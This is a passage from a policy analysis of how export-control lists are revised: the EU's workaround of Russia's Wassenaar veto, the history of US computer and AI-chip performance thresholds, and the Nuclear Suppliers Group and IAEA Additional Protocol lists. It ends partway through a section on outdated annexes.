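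Several of the laser changes loosened the controls. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that when the EU copied the export control groups' latest decisions into its own list, it doubled the general power limit for one common class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Factories now use these lasers widely, and a limit that catches ordinary equipment wastes licensing officials' time. So members can still change the numbers in existing entries despite the veto, at least upwards, because a member under sanctions has little reason to block a change that frees goods for trade.

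Most of the failed proposals concerned newer technology, above all quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Governments that wanted these controls began to adopt them separately. CSIS lists a series of national measures on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in 2024, beginning with France in February. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan extended their controls within three days of each other in September, and Norway acted in October. New Zealand added national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing in October 2025.

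The American rule of 6 September 2024 also created a way to coordinate without a vote. It covers 24 technologies and lets American companies export each one without an individual licence to countries that have equivalent controls on it. Eleven countries qualified at first, nine of them in Europe, though not each for every technology. A government that copies the American control gets easier trade, and one that does not cannot stop others from copying it. But the United States alone decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, whereas each of the 42 Wassenaar states can veto a change to the Arrangement's lists.

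National lists worked less well inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. If France requires a licence to export a quantum computer and a neighbouring member state does not, a seller can ship the machine to the neighbour and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the Commission, cited this kind of loophole to argue for a single European list. Companies also had to follow national lists that differed in wording and coverage.

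### The EU's September 2025 update

The EU keeps its common list of dual-use items in Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, which binds all 27 member states. The Commission updates the list through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, can each object within two months, and either can extend that period by two months.

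Article 17 lets the Commission change the list only to reflect commitments that the member states took on by ratifying treaties or "accepted as members of" the international export control groups. For years the Commission used this power to copy what those groups had agreed, so if Russia blocked an item in Vienna, the Commission had no agreed entry to copy.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (January 2024) proposed a way around the veto. Member states would confirm among themselves that they accepted the blocked controls, and the Commission would treat this as the commitment that Article 17 requires. The Council of the European Union responded cautiously, inviting further analysis of whether the article could be used for "temporarily introducing new items".

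On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission consulted the governments' experts in June and adopted the update on 8 September. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked it, and it took effect on 15 November. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) explains that the update included both the changes the regimes had agreed in 2024 and the EU's first emerging-technology controls that the regimes had not agreed. The latter are numbered in a new 500 series, which sets them apart from the other entries. They cover quantum computers and their cooling systems, equipment for making and testing chips, high-performance chips, 3D printers for metal, and machines that assemble peptides (short chains of amino acids).

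The legal basis rests on a generous reading of Article 17. The article refers to commitments accepted as members of a regime, which most naturally means commitments the regime has adopted. The Commission read it to include commitments that member states take on individually while belonging to the regime, which its memorandum describes as not yet added to the Arrangement's own list. In 2021, the OPCW's members similarly settled a dispute over police use of chemicals by interpreting the Convention rather than changing its schedules. In the Commission's case, though, the states that accepted the reading are the ones it binds, so its weakness matters less. An exporter who lost a sale would have more reason to challenge it.

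The Commission has already used the route a second time:

| Step | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Member states report further commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the new list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication, after the period for objections | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

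The first update took 176 days from the member states' notice to entry into force, and the second took 219. The 2026 update extended the chip controls to more chips designed for data centres and added equipment for the most advanced form of chip printing, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. It also relaxed one of the previous year's additions by removing the general control on technology for developing, producing or using quantum computers. The computers themselves stayed on the list, and narrower controls on some of their components remained. The Council's word "temporarily" has had little effect so far, since the blocked items are still on the list and others have been added.

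This procedure still depends on unanimity, but among a smaller group of states that have more in common. The Commission relied on the agreement of all 27 EU member states, so a single government could probably have kept an item off the list by refusing to accept the commitment.

The new entries also apply to sales to Russia, because EU sanctions ban the sale of whatever dual-use goods Annex I lists. Russia's veto in Vienna therefore delayed uniform European controls on sales to other countries but did not protect Russia's own access to these goods in Europe.

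### A repair or a break

The European Commission presents the update as a repair, and its White Paper still called the multilateral approach the best way to build strong export controls. Most of the items had already been discussed in the Arrangement, and the member states had accepted them as members of it. The update undid some of the fragmentation that Russia's veto had caused. After it took effect, the Netherlands changed its national rules to match, backdating them to the same day. SIPRI notes that no state made a significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes, which it takes as a sign that many states still value them.

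Others see the system fragmenting. Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch industry body, described the update as a break with the existing system, in which international agreement came first. The Scowcroft issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* argues that governments increasingly rely on their own regimes as consensus erodes, and that this speeds up fragmentation. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, himself called the amendments a significant shift away from reliance on international consensus.

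If the Arrangement later adopts the 500 series items, the EU will have moved early on a common rule. Otherwise, the members will have one list that all 42 support and several longer lists that smaller groups maintain. The second outcome looks more likely while the war lasts, given two years of EU-only additions. It would also weaken the incentive to compromise in Vienna, since a government that can get a control adopted in Brussels has less need to bargain with Moscow.

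Some of the harm would fall on members that have done nothing to obstruct the Arrangement. India, Türkiye and South Africa have a say over the common list but none over the EU's. The common list also influences countries outside the Arrangement, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have adopted similar controls. The EU's list has some influence outside the EU as well. Norway copies Annex I into its own regulations and was expected to do so again with the 2026 additions, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

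### "Wassenaar minus one"

Some officials and analysts would rather end the Russian veto by continuing the arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". American and EU officials discussed it at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024.

Expelling Russia is the most direct option and the least practical. The Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS says expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia. Russia has reasons to stay, since membership gives it international status and lets it block controls that might harm its interests. Reinsch adds that other members would oppose an expulsion, so the result would be "minus three or four" members. A new consensus body could avoid this problem by adopting a rule at its founding that a state does not vote on its own suspension, but the Arrangement would now need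 Russia's consent to add such a rule.

The other states could instead leave and found a new regime. This would avoid Russia's veto but disrupt the laws of the many countries that rely on the Wassenaar lists. The new group would also need to agree on its purpose. European governments fear that an American-led regime would openly target China and damage their trade with it, whereas under the present Arrangement they do not have to name an adversary.

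Reinsch prefers a set of smaller regimes, each covering one technology and limited to the countries that produce it. The best evidence for this approach is the American effort to control chip-making machines. The United States announced its controls alone in October 2022 and within months had secured similar ones from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Agreement was easier because few countries make these machines, and those that do are American partners. Reinsch concedes that other technologies may have more producers. In AI, the approach would suit hardware better than models, because companies in many more countries, including China, can train a model than can build the most advanced chip-making machines.

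A less ambitious course is to leave the Arrangement as it is and work around it, as the American licence exception and the EU's updates do. European industry groups have disagreed about how far to go. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 machinery and plant manufacturers, mostly in Germany, wanted governments to implement proposals that the members had discussed, even those Russia vetoed. Two Swedish industry associations asked for a separate EU regime.

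Building around the Arrangement works only for willing governments. A state outside the common controls can sell what the others refuse to sell, and no procedure for updating a list, with or without a veto, can bind it. CSIS counts fewer than forty countries prepared to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also decides by consensus and includes Russia, likewise has to rely on a coalition of willing governments.

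## Computer performance limits in export controls since the 1990s

Governments license exports of fast computers because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help to design a nuclear weapon. Since the early 1990s they have required a licence for computers above a set performance limit, and they have been revising these limits for longer than any other numerical limits on computing. The United States, whose companies dominated the market, revised its limit most often, by executive rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement also had a common limit, which its members could change only by consensus.

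These ceilings apply to the speed of a machine or chip, not to the total compute of a training run. As technology improved, officials had to raise them and twice had to replace the unit of measurement.

### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 to 2006 American exporters rated a computer by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, reprints the method. The exporter first works out how many millions of operations each processor performs per second (R). The next step adjusts this rate for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the processor handles:

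TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter takes the highest result for each processor and then adds the processors together, counting the fastest in full and discounting the others:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

C is the weight given to each processor after the first when calculating a computer's total performance. It is 0.75 for processors that share memory. For processors that don't, it is at most 0.75 and falls to 0.30 or less after the 256th processor.

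In 2002 the debate centred on a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, rates one such chip at 6,500 MTOPS. If all 32 share memory, the formula gives 6,500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75), or about 158,000 MTOPS. The study puts the whole server at 190,000 MTOPS, which implies about 7,800 per chip, so the study's two figures probably refer to different versions of the chip.

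### Seven rises in eight years

The table shows the most powerful computer that an American company could export without an individual licence. The first two ceilings applied generally. From 1996 the figures are for "Tier 3", a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The January 1996 date is that of the Commerce Department's rule, though President Clinton announced the ceiling in October 1995. The dates from July 1999 to January 2002 are those of the announcements.

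| Date | Ceiling | Factor over previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit |
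| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops | 2.0 |

The ceiling rose seven times between 1994 and 2002, by a factor of 974 in total and an average factor of 2.7 each time. Five of these rises came in the thirty months from July 1999 to January 2002. The Tier 3 ceilings, which are comparable with each other, rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months.

A fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

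But the ceiling also rose past levels that mattered to weapons designers. In 2001, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The next ceiling was 190,000 MTOPS. Defence officials acknowledged that they had based this figure on the market and on what they thought they could still control, not on a list of military uses.

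### The notice to Congress

Before 1997 the executive could raise the performance limit without waiting for Congress. Meanwhile, American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute without the required licences. In November 1997 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 (*Public Law 105-85*), under which a new limit could take effect only 180 days after the President sent Congress a report justifying it.

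The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*). McLoughlin and Fergusson give the earlier period as 120 days, but that was the wait for removing a country from Tier 3.

The Act also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS but below the licence ceiling to a Tier 3 country. If any of five senior officials objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Congress received a report on any rise in the ceiling and time to read it, but could stop the rise only by passing another law.

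The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found that the President's reports did not meet the Act's requirements. These findings covered the increases of July 1999 (*Export Controls*, 1999), January 2001 (*Export Controls*, 2001) and January 2002 (*Export Controls*, 2002), and the new unit (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). In 2000 GAO noted that the administration had justified the 1999 increase by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that no law or regulation defined.

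The 2002 case shows how the executive set its limits. A computer industry coalition asked for a higher ceiling in August 2001. The President's report, dated 28 December, predicted that ten named companies would be selling 32-chip Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Commerce could have checked the prediction with a formal study of foreign availability, but officials said they lacked the resources. The existing ceiling also did little to restrict trade. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15.

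Commerce replied that it had reviewed the market thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but maintained that the government could no longer control such computers effectively, because buyers could link smaller ones together. GAO's argument about availability was stronger, but the increase still took effect in March 2002. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the notice rule, which had delayed several increases but prevented none.

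Other governments had even less say in the American limits. The United States had agreed with Japan in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer sales, but in 1993 it raised its ceiling to 2,000 MTOPS on its own. Japan protested and raised its ceiling only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose other members stayed at 28,000. The computers American companies could sell without a licence were then nearly seven times as powerful as those their competitors could, and State Department officials worried that this would make agreement on other controls harder.

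### Why a higher number was not enough

By then MTOPS was no longer a meaningful measure of performance. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defence departments had already concluded that it was a poor basis for export control. One reason was its adjustment for word length, which counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one. A processor that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore scored twice as high on the short ones. Makers of cheap chips had added many such operations to speed up sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that counting them overstated the chips' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two.

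Clustering was the deeper problem, because a buyer can link many uncontrolled computers over a network and run one calculation across them. GAO's *Export Controls*, from December 2000, judged the system ineffective because it controlled machines one at a time. Commerce had suggested three remedies, but GAO concluded that none would solve the problem and recommended a panel of experts, which Commerce and Defence opposed.

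How well a cluster could replace a supercomputer was disputed. An October 2001 Defence Department analysis found that clusters did not match a single machine of the same rating, and GAO reported that a home-made cluster could be harder to run than to build. Clusters could undermine the performance limit for only some calculations.

Replacing the unit was difficult because Congress had written "composite theoretical performance" into the 1997 Act. The Commerce Secretary said in 2002 that only a new law could remove it. In 2006 the administration changed the unit without a new law, although the Act still referred to the old one. The President sent Congress the usual report on 3 February with a ceiling in the new unit, and the rule took effect on 24 April. This was a broad reading of the power to set a new "level", because the administration had not raised the number in the old unit.

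### Adjusted peak performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) credits the new formula to a committee of industry and government representatives that advises the Commerce Department. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and members accepted it unanimously that December. The proposal followed a decade of complaints about the old unit and became a U.S. rule in about a year.

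Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. Each processor's rate R, in trillions of such operations a second (teraflops), gets a weight W, and the exporter adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed each type achieved on the calculations that concerned the government.

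The guide uses the Cray XT3 as an example, a supercomputer that connects ordinary AMD chips through a network Cray designed. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 teraflops. Applying the weighting of 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops per processor. A machine with 1,024 processors scores 1.6 weighted teraflops, about twice the 2006 ceiling of 0.75.

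A buyer could instead link 256 four-processor servers over a standard Ethernet network, again using 1,024 processors of the same speed. But under the guide, the exporter rates such a cluster by its fastest single server, which scores 0.00624, less than one per cent of the ceiling. The new unit left the clustering problem unsolved because it removed clusters built from ordinary parts from the control and concentrated on machines that only a few companies could make. According to the Bureau, the 0.75 ceiling took account of clusters that China had already built, some of which ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

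Officials also had to convert the regulations' other MTOPS limits. Where Wassenaar had no equivalent, they looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. During this work they found an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS, although no computer that slow had needed a national security licence for years. Earlier revisions had repeatedly missed it, which shows how a threshold repeated in several provisions can be left out of date in one of them.

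The Bureau expected the new ceiling to cut licence applications by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over six months. Later increases went through Wassenaar. Its December 2009 Plenary raised the ceiling to 1.5 weighted teraflops, but the President's report did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. By the early 2020s the common ceiling was 70 weighted teraflops, about 93 times the 2006 figure. It had doubled about every two and a half years, half as often as the American ceiling did when it was measured in MTOPS.

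### Chips that sat just below the line

Developers train AI models mostly with operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which were deliberately left out of the 2006 formula. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it trains a model. When the United States restricted China's access to AI chips in October 2022, it therefore needed a different unit, and it applied the limit to the chip instead of the computer.

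The unit, in its present form, is total processing performance (TPP). It takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs per second, in trillions (MacTOPS), doubles it because each step contains two operations, and multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The Nvidia A100 performs 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992.

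The October 2022 rule used an almost identical product of bits and operations. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, exceeding the first by four per cent. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 needed no licence because it met only one of the two conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the data-exchange limit.

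The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test. A press release by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explains that the new rule dropped the data-exchange condition, kept the performance threshold and added a limit on performance density. This is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, and the trade publication Export Compliance Daily give the thresholds. A chip falls under the control if it fits any row:

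| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density limit lets the measure account for buyers clustering smaller chips. If a manufacturer split the A100's design into three equal chips and sold them in sets, each chip would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 6.04. If the design were split into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need a licence, but a buyer would have to connect more chips and would lose speed in doing so.

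As with the exemption for reporting software flaws, officials could not sort products by performance alone, so the rule also depends on a chip's purpose. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it excludes some chips not meant for data centres, such as certain high-end gaming chips. CSET notes that other gaming chips did come under control.

The revision took effect on 16 November 2023, 405 days after the first rule came out. This was quick compared with the other procedures, because the executive needed neither a vote nor a report to Congress. The Bureau invited public comments only after it had written the rule. During those 13 months, Chinese companies could buy chips that the government considered useful for training military AI.

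Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, this time without changing the thresholds, and it allowed sales to resume that summer. An instruction to one company takes effect at once, but other companies cannot read it in the regulations and plan around it.

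The published entry also kept changing. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added duties for companies to check who was buying their chips, and in February it had to correct the entry's text in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

In January 2026 the Bureau loosened its policy on China but still required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It had generally refused these licences. It now considers them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies. The TPP at which a company can expect a refusal is now more than four times higher, and the policy also depends on memory bandwidth, which neither the 2022 nor the 2023 threshold included.

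## Nuclear supplier lists and the IAEA Board of Governors

The United States can change its chip thresholds alone, but many countries sell nuclear equipment, so groups of exporting governments have kept shared lists of that equipment since 1974. They have revised the lists about forty times without amending a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Its 35-state Board of Governors has two powers to change what nuclear agreements cover, but has used neither.

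### "Especially designed or prepared"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The others must accept safeguards, the inspections and records through which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under Article III.2, parties may supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), only if the nuclear material comes under safeguards.

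The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". Adding a definition would take a formal amendment, which a majority of all parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board. Any nuclear-weapon state or Board member in the treaty could therefore block it.

Exporters agreed on a common interpretation instead. In 1971 a group of parties and future parties began meeting under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and became known as the Zangger Committee. The committee published two memoranda in 1974 (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). Memorandum A sets out how exporters ensure that safeguards will apply. Memorandum B lists the items that count as especially designed or prepared, and exporters call it the trigger list because selling any of these items triggers the safeguards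 requirement.

The entries make the treaty's phrase specific enough for a customs officer to apply. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, gives the example of a reactor pressure vessel, where the entry covers only metal vessels especially designed or prepared to hold a reactor's core. The test depends on what the maker built the item for, so it does not cover ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use.

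The memoranda are not part of the treaty. Member governments write to the IAEA that they will follow them, and the Agency circulates the text as an information circular without approving it. A party outside the Committee is still bound by Article III.2 but can decide for itself what the phrase covers. The Committee has therefore sought wider support at the conferences that NPT members hold every five years. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000) attached what earlier conferences had said about the Committee's work.

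The Committee's members decide by consensus. They had revised the trigger list 14 times by 2020, and the University of Liège reported that they published a new consolidated version on 21 November 2025.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters, including some then outside the treaty, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export conditions stricter than the treaty's, and published their guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China.

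The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list is slightly longer than the Zangger Committee's. The Committee interprets the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article III.2, which concerns equipment for special fissionable material. The Group wrote its own rules, so it could also list plants that convert natural uranium into a form suitable for nuclear use, an earlier step in making fuel.

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on imports, many of which were not on any trigger list. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list, for dual-use goods. It includes flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes such as the rotors of uranium-enrichment centrifuges. A trigger list item should go only to a buyer under safeguards. For a dual-use item, the supplier checks what the buyer will do with it, and should refuse a sale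 for nuclear explosives or for nuclear fuel work outside safeguards.

Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can propose a change to its lists. Technical experts from the member governments examine the proposal, and the Plenary, where all members sit, decides on it by consensus, usually at a yearly meeting. One state can therefore block a change, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Still, by 2023 the group had revised the trigger list and its guidelines 14 times, and the dual-use list and its guidelines 11 times.

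These revisions included a general review of both lists, which the members began in 2010 and finished in 2013. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that a panel of safeguards specialists counted ten new trigger list entries between 1997 and 2019, four of them from 2013. A general review can therefore catch items that yearly meetings have missed, although the count excludes the many corrections to existing entries.

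Russia's war against Ukraine has done less damage to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to SIPRI, the export control regimes, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, still made small updates to their lists in 2025, and it reports vetoes only in Wassenaar. One likely reason is that Russia is a large exporter of reactors and has an interest in rules that its competitors also follow.

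### Changing an item and changing a rule

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists identify the items its rules cover, and its guidelines set the conditions under which members may sell them. The group changes both by consensus, but changes to the lists have gone very differently from changes to the guidelines.

In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell trigger list items only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India does not qualify, because it keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group agreed that members could sell to India's inspected civilian facilities anyway. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted at a first meeting in August, but they gave way at a second in September. The decision let members sell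 India almost everything on the group's two lists without changing an entry on either.

The 2011 change tightened the rules on equipment and technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The guidelines had previously asked suppliers to show restraint, but they now set conditions, including that the buyer belongs to the NPT, complies with its safeguards agreement and has accepted the IAEA's extra inspection rules or a regional arrangement. The discussion took about seven years. Countries that might want to enrich their own uranium saw the stricter rules as a limit on their industry, and some of these countries were members, so the group had to find wording they could accept.

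A list change can still have political weight. In 2007 the group added special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants, and in 2011 the new conditions applied to them as well. From then on, adding any part of an enrichment plant to the list also limited which countries could buy it. The effect of revising a compute threshold in an AI agreement will likewise depend on what developers above the threshold have to do.

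### Neptunium, americium and Article XX

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, defines the materials that its safeguards cover. *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999) quotes the definition of special fissionable material in Article XX, which includes plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and "such other fissionable material" as the Board of Governors determines from time to time. The Board can therefore extend the definition without amending the Statute.

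The Board considered doing so in the late 1990s for neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel and can be used in a nuclear explosive. According to Mayhew, almost nobody had separated either from used fuel when governments approved the Statute in 1956. The quantities later grew, as plant operators had more reason to remove the two from highly radioactive waste. In April 1999, *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, published by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, reported a warning by the physicist David Albright. He said that a reprocessing plant could extract both materials while fully complying with its safeguards obligations, and that a state without nuclear weapons could build up a stock that no inspector would see.

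In September 1999 the Board left the definition unchanged and approved a voluntary scheme. States would agree by letter to report their exports of the separated materials, and the Agency would check whether reprocessing plants were extracting neptunium. According to the IAEA's record of its General Conference that month, a speaker described the past year as one of efforts to reach consensus on the two materials.

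The duty was light, as the American part of the scheme shows. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began requiring yearly reports from exporters, citing a commitment to the IAEA on voluntary tracking. NRC's *Annual Report of Exports of Americium & Neptunium in 2000* (2001) consists of short submissions, including a one-page letter from a company that had shipped material to Britain and two pages from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

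The Board had practical reasons to stop there. Governments considered both materials less dangerous than plutonium or enriched uranium, and little of either existed in separated form, although all used reactor fuel contains them. Reprocessing plants had mostly sent them to waste without measuring them, so full safeguards would have required operators and inspectors to start accounting for them.

Using Article XX would also have achieved less than the Statute suggests. Most states accept IAEA inspections through a standard text, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. If the Board votes to add a material after a state's agreement takes effect, paragraph 112 brings that material under safeguards in that state only once the state accepts the addition. Dozens of governments would have had to accept the change, and those with something to hide would have had no reason to.

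The voluntary scheme thus obtained much of the same information from willing states, and sooner. It did not address Albright's case, since a state that wanted a secret stock could decline to write a letter. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of specialists, did not face these constraints when it drafted a new treaty to ban making material for weapons. Its proposed treaty covered both elements as well as plutonium and enriched uranium, as WISE's *Draft fissile materials cutoff pact* reports.

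### Article 16 of the Additional Protocol

The IAEA had given its Board a stronger power by the time of the neptunium debate. The discoveries in Iraq and concealed nuclear activities in North Korea had shown that inspectors needed to look for undeclared activities. On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. Joining is voluntary, but if a state with a comprehensive agreement joins, its protocol must contain all of the model's provisions, according to the foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

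The protocol has two annexes, neither of which restricts trade. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). Each year a state must report the scale of these activities at each location. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials. A state reports its exports of these items every quarter and confirms imports if the Agency asks.

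IAEA analysts compare exporters' and importers' reports and follow up when they do not match. If a state with a protocol reports a sale to a state without one, the IAEA learns about equipment that the buyer had no duty to declare. Goodman and Stern write that timelines built from such data have sometimes contradicted what the IAEA had heard from other sources.

The content of Annex II came indirectly from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1993 the IAEA's Secretariat proposed that states voluntarily report exports of the items on the suppliers' trigger list "as amended from time to time". The Board accepted the list for convenience only and insisted on approving each later change. It approved two changes, in 1994 and 1996. A footnote in the IAEA's published draft protocol identifies Annex II as the list that the Board had agreed for this scheme on 24 February 1993.

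The Secretariat's wording would have updated the reporting list automatically whenever the suppliers revised theirs. It would also have let a group most IAEA members do not belong to decide what those members should report. The Board kept control, and the list has changed only when the Board has acted.

The negotiators of the protocol knew that both annexes would become outdated, and in 1996 they argued over who should decide on changes. Some wanted every state with a protocol to agree, and others wanted approval by the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit. Opponents of both ideas feared the procedure would be too cumbersome. Belgium suggested the compromise that became Article 16.b, under which the Board may amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts" that the Board sets up. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

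"Open-ended" means any IAEA member may send an expert, whether or not it sits on the Board. The negotiators rejected a proposal to let the Secretariat choose the experts, so each expert represents a government. They also agreed that the group would follow the Board's established practice, which Goodman and Stern take to mean consensus unless the participants decide otherwise. If the experts disagree, they can send the Board a set of options.

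Article 16 gives no voting rule for the Board, so Article VI of the Statute applies. Under it, the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so 18 votes are enough even if all 35 members vote. The Board prefers consensus but votes on divisive matters. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

A state that disagrees with an amendment can argue against it in the working group and, if it has a seat on the Board, vote against it there. It cannot then opt out, nor can it call for a decision by the full membership, as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. About three quarters of the roughly 180 states with comprehensive agreements have a protocol in force, and one Board decision would change the duties of all of them on the same day. Sevini and colleagues explain that the drafters wanted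 to prevent states from having different reporting requirements.

The Board's strong power to amend the annexes helped the negotiators finish. They could not agree whether Annex I should cover tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the force of advanced nuclear weapons. The chair proposed keeping the items on which everyone agreed and reminded delegates that the Board could amend the annex later. Tritium has stayed off the list. Goodman and Stern reported in 2023 that no government had ever formally proposed amending either annex.

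### How far the annex has fallen behind

While Annex II stood still, the suppliers added ten entries to the trigger list from which it came. The panel that Sevini and colleagues summarise gives the years:

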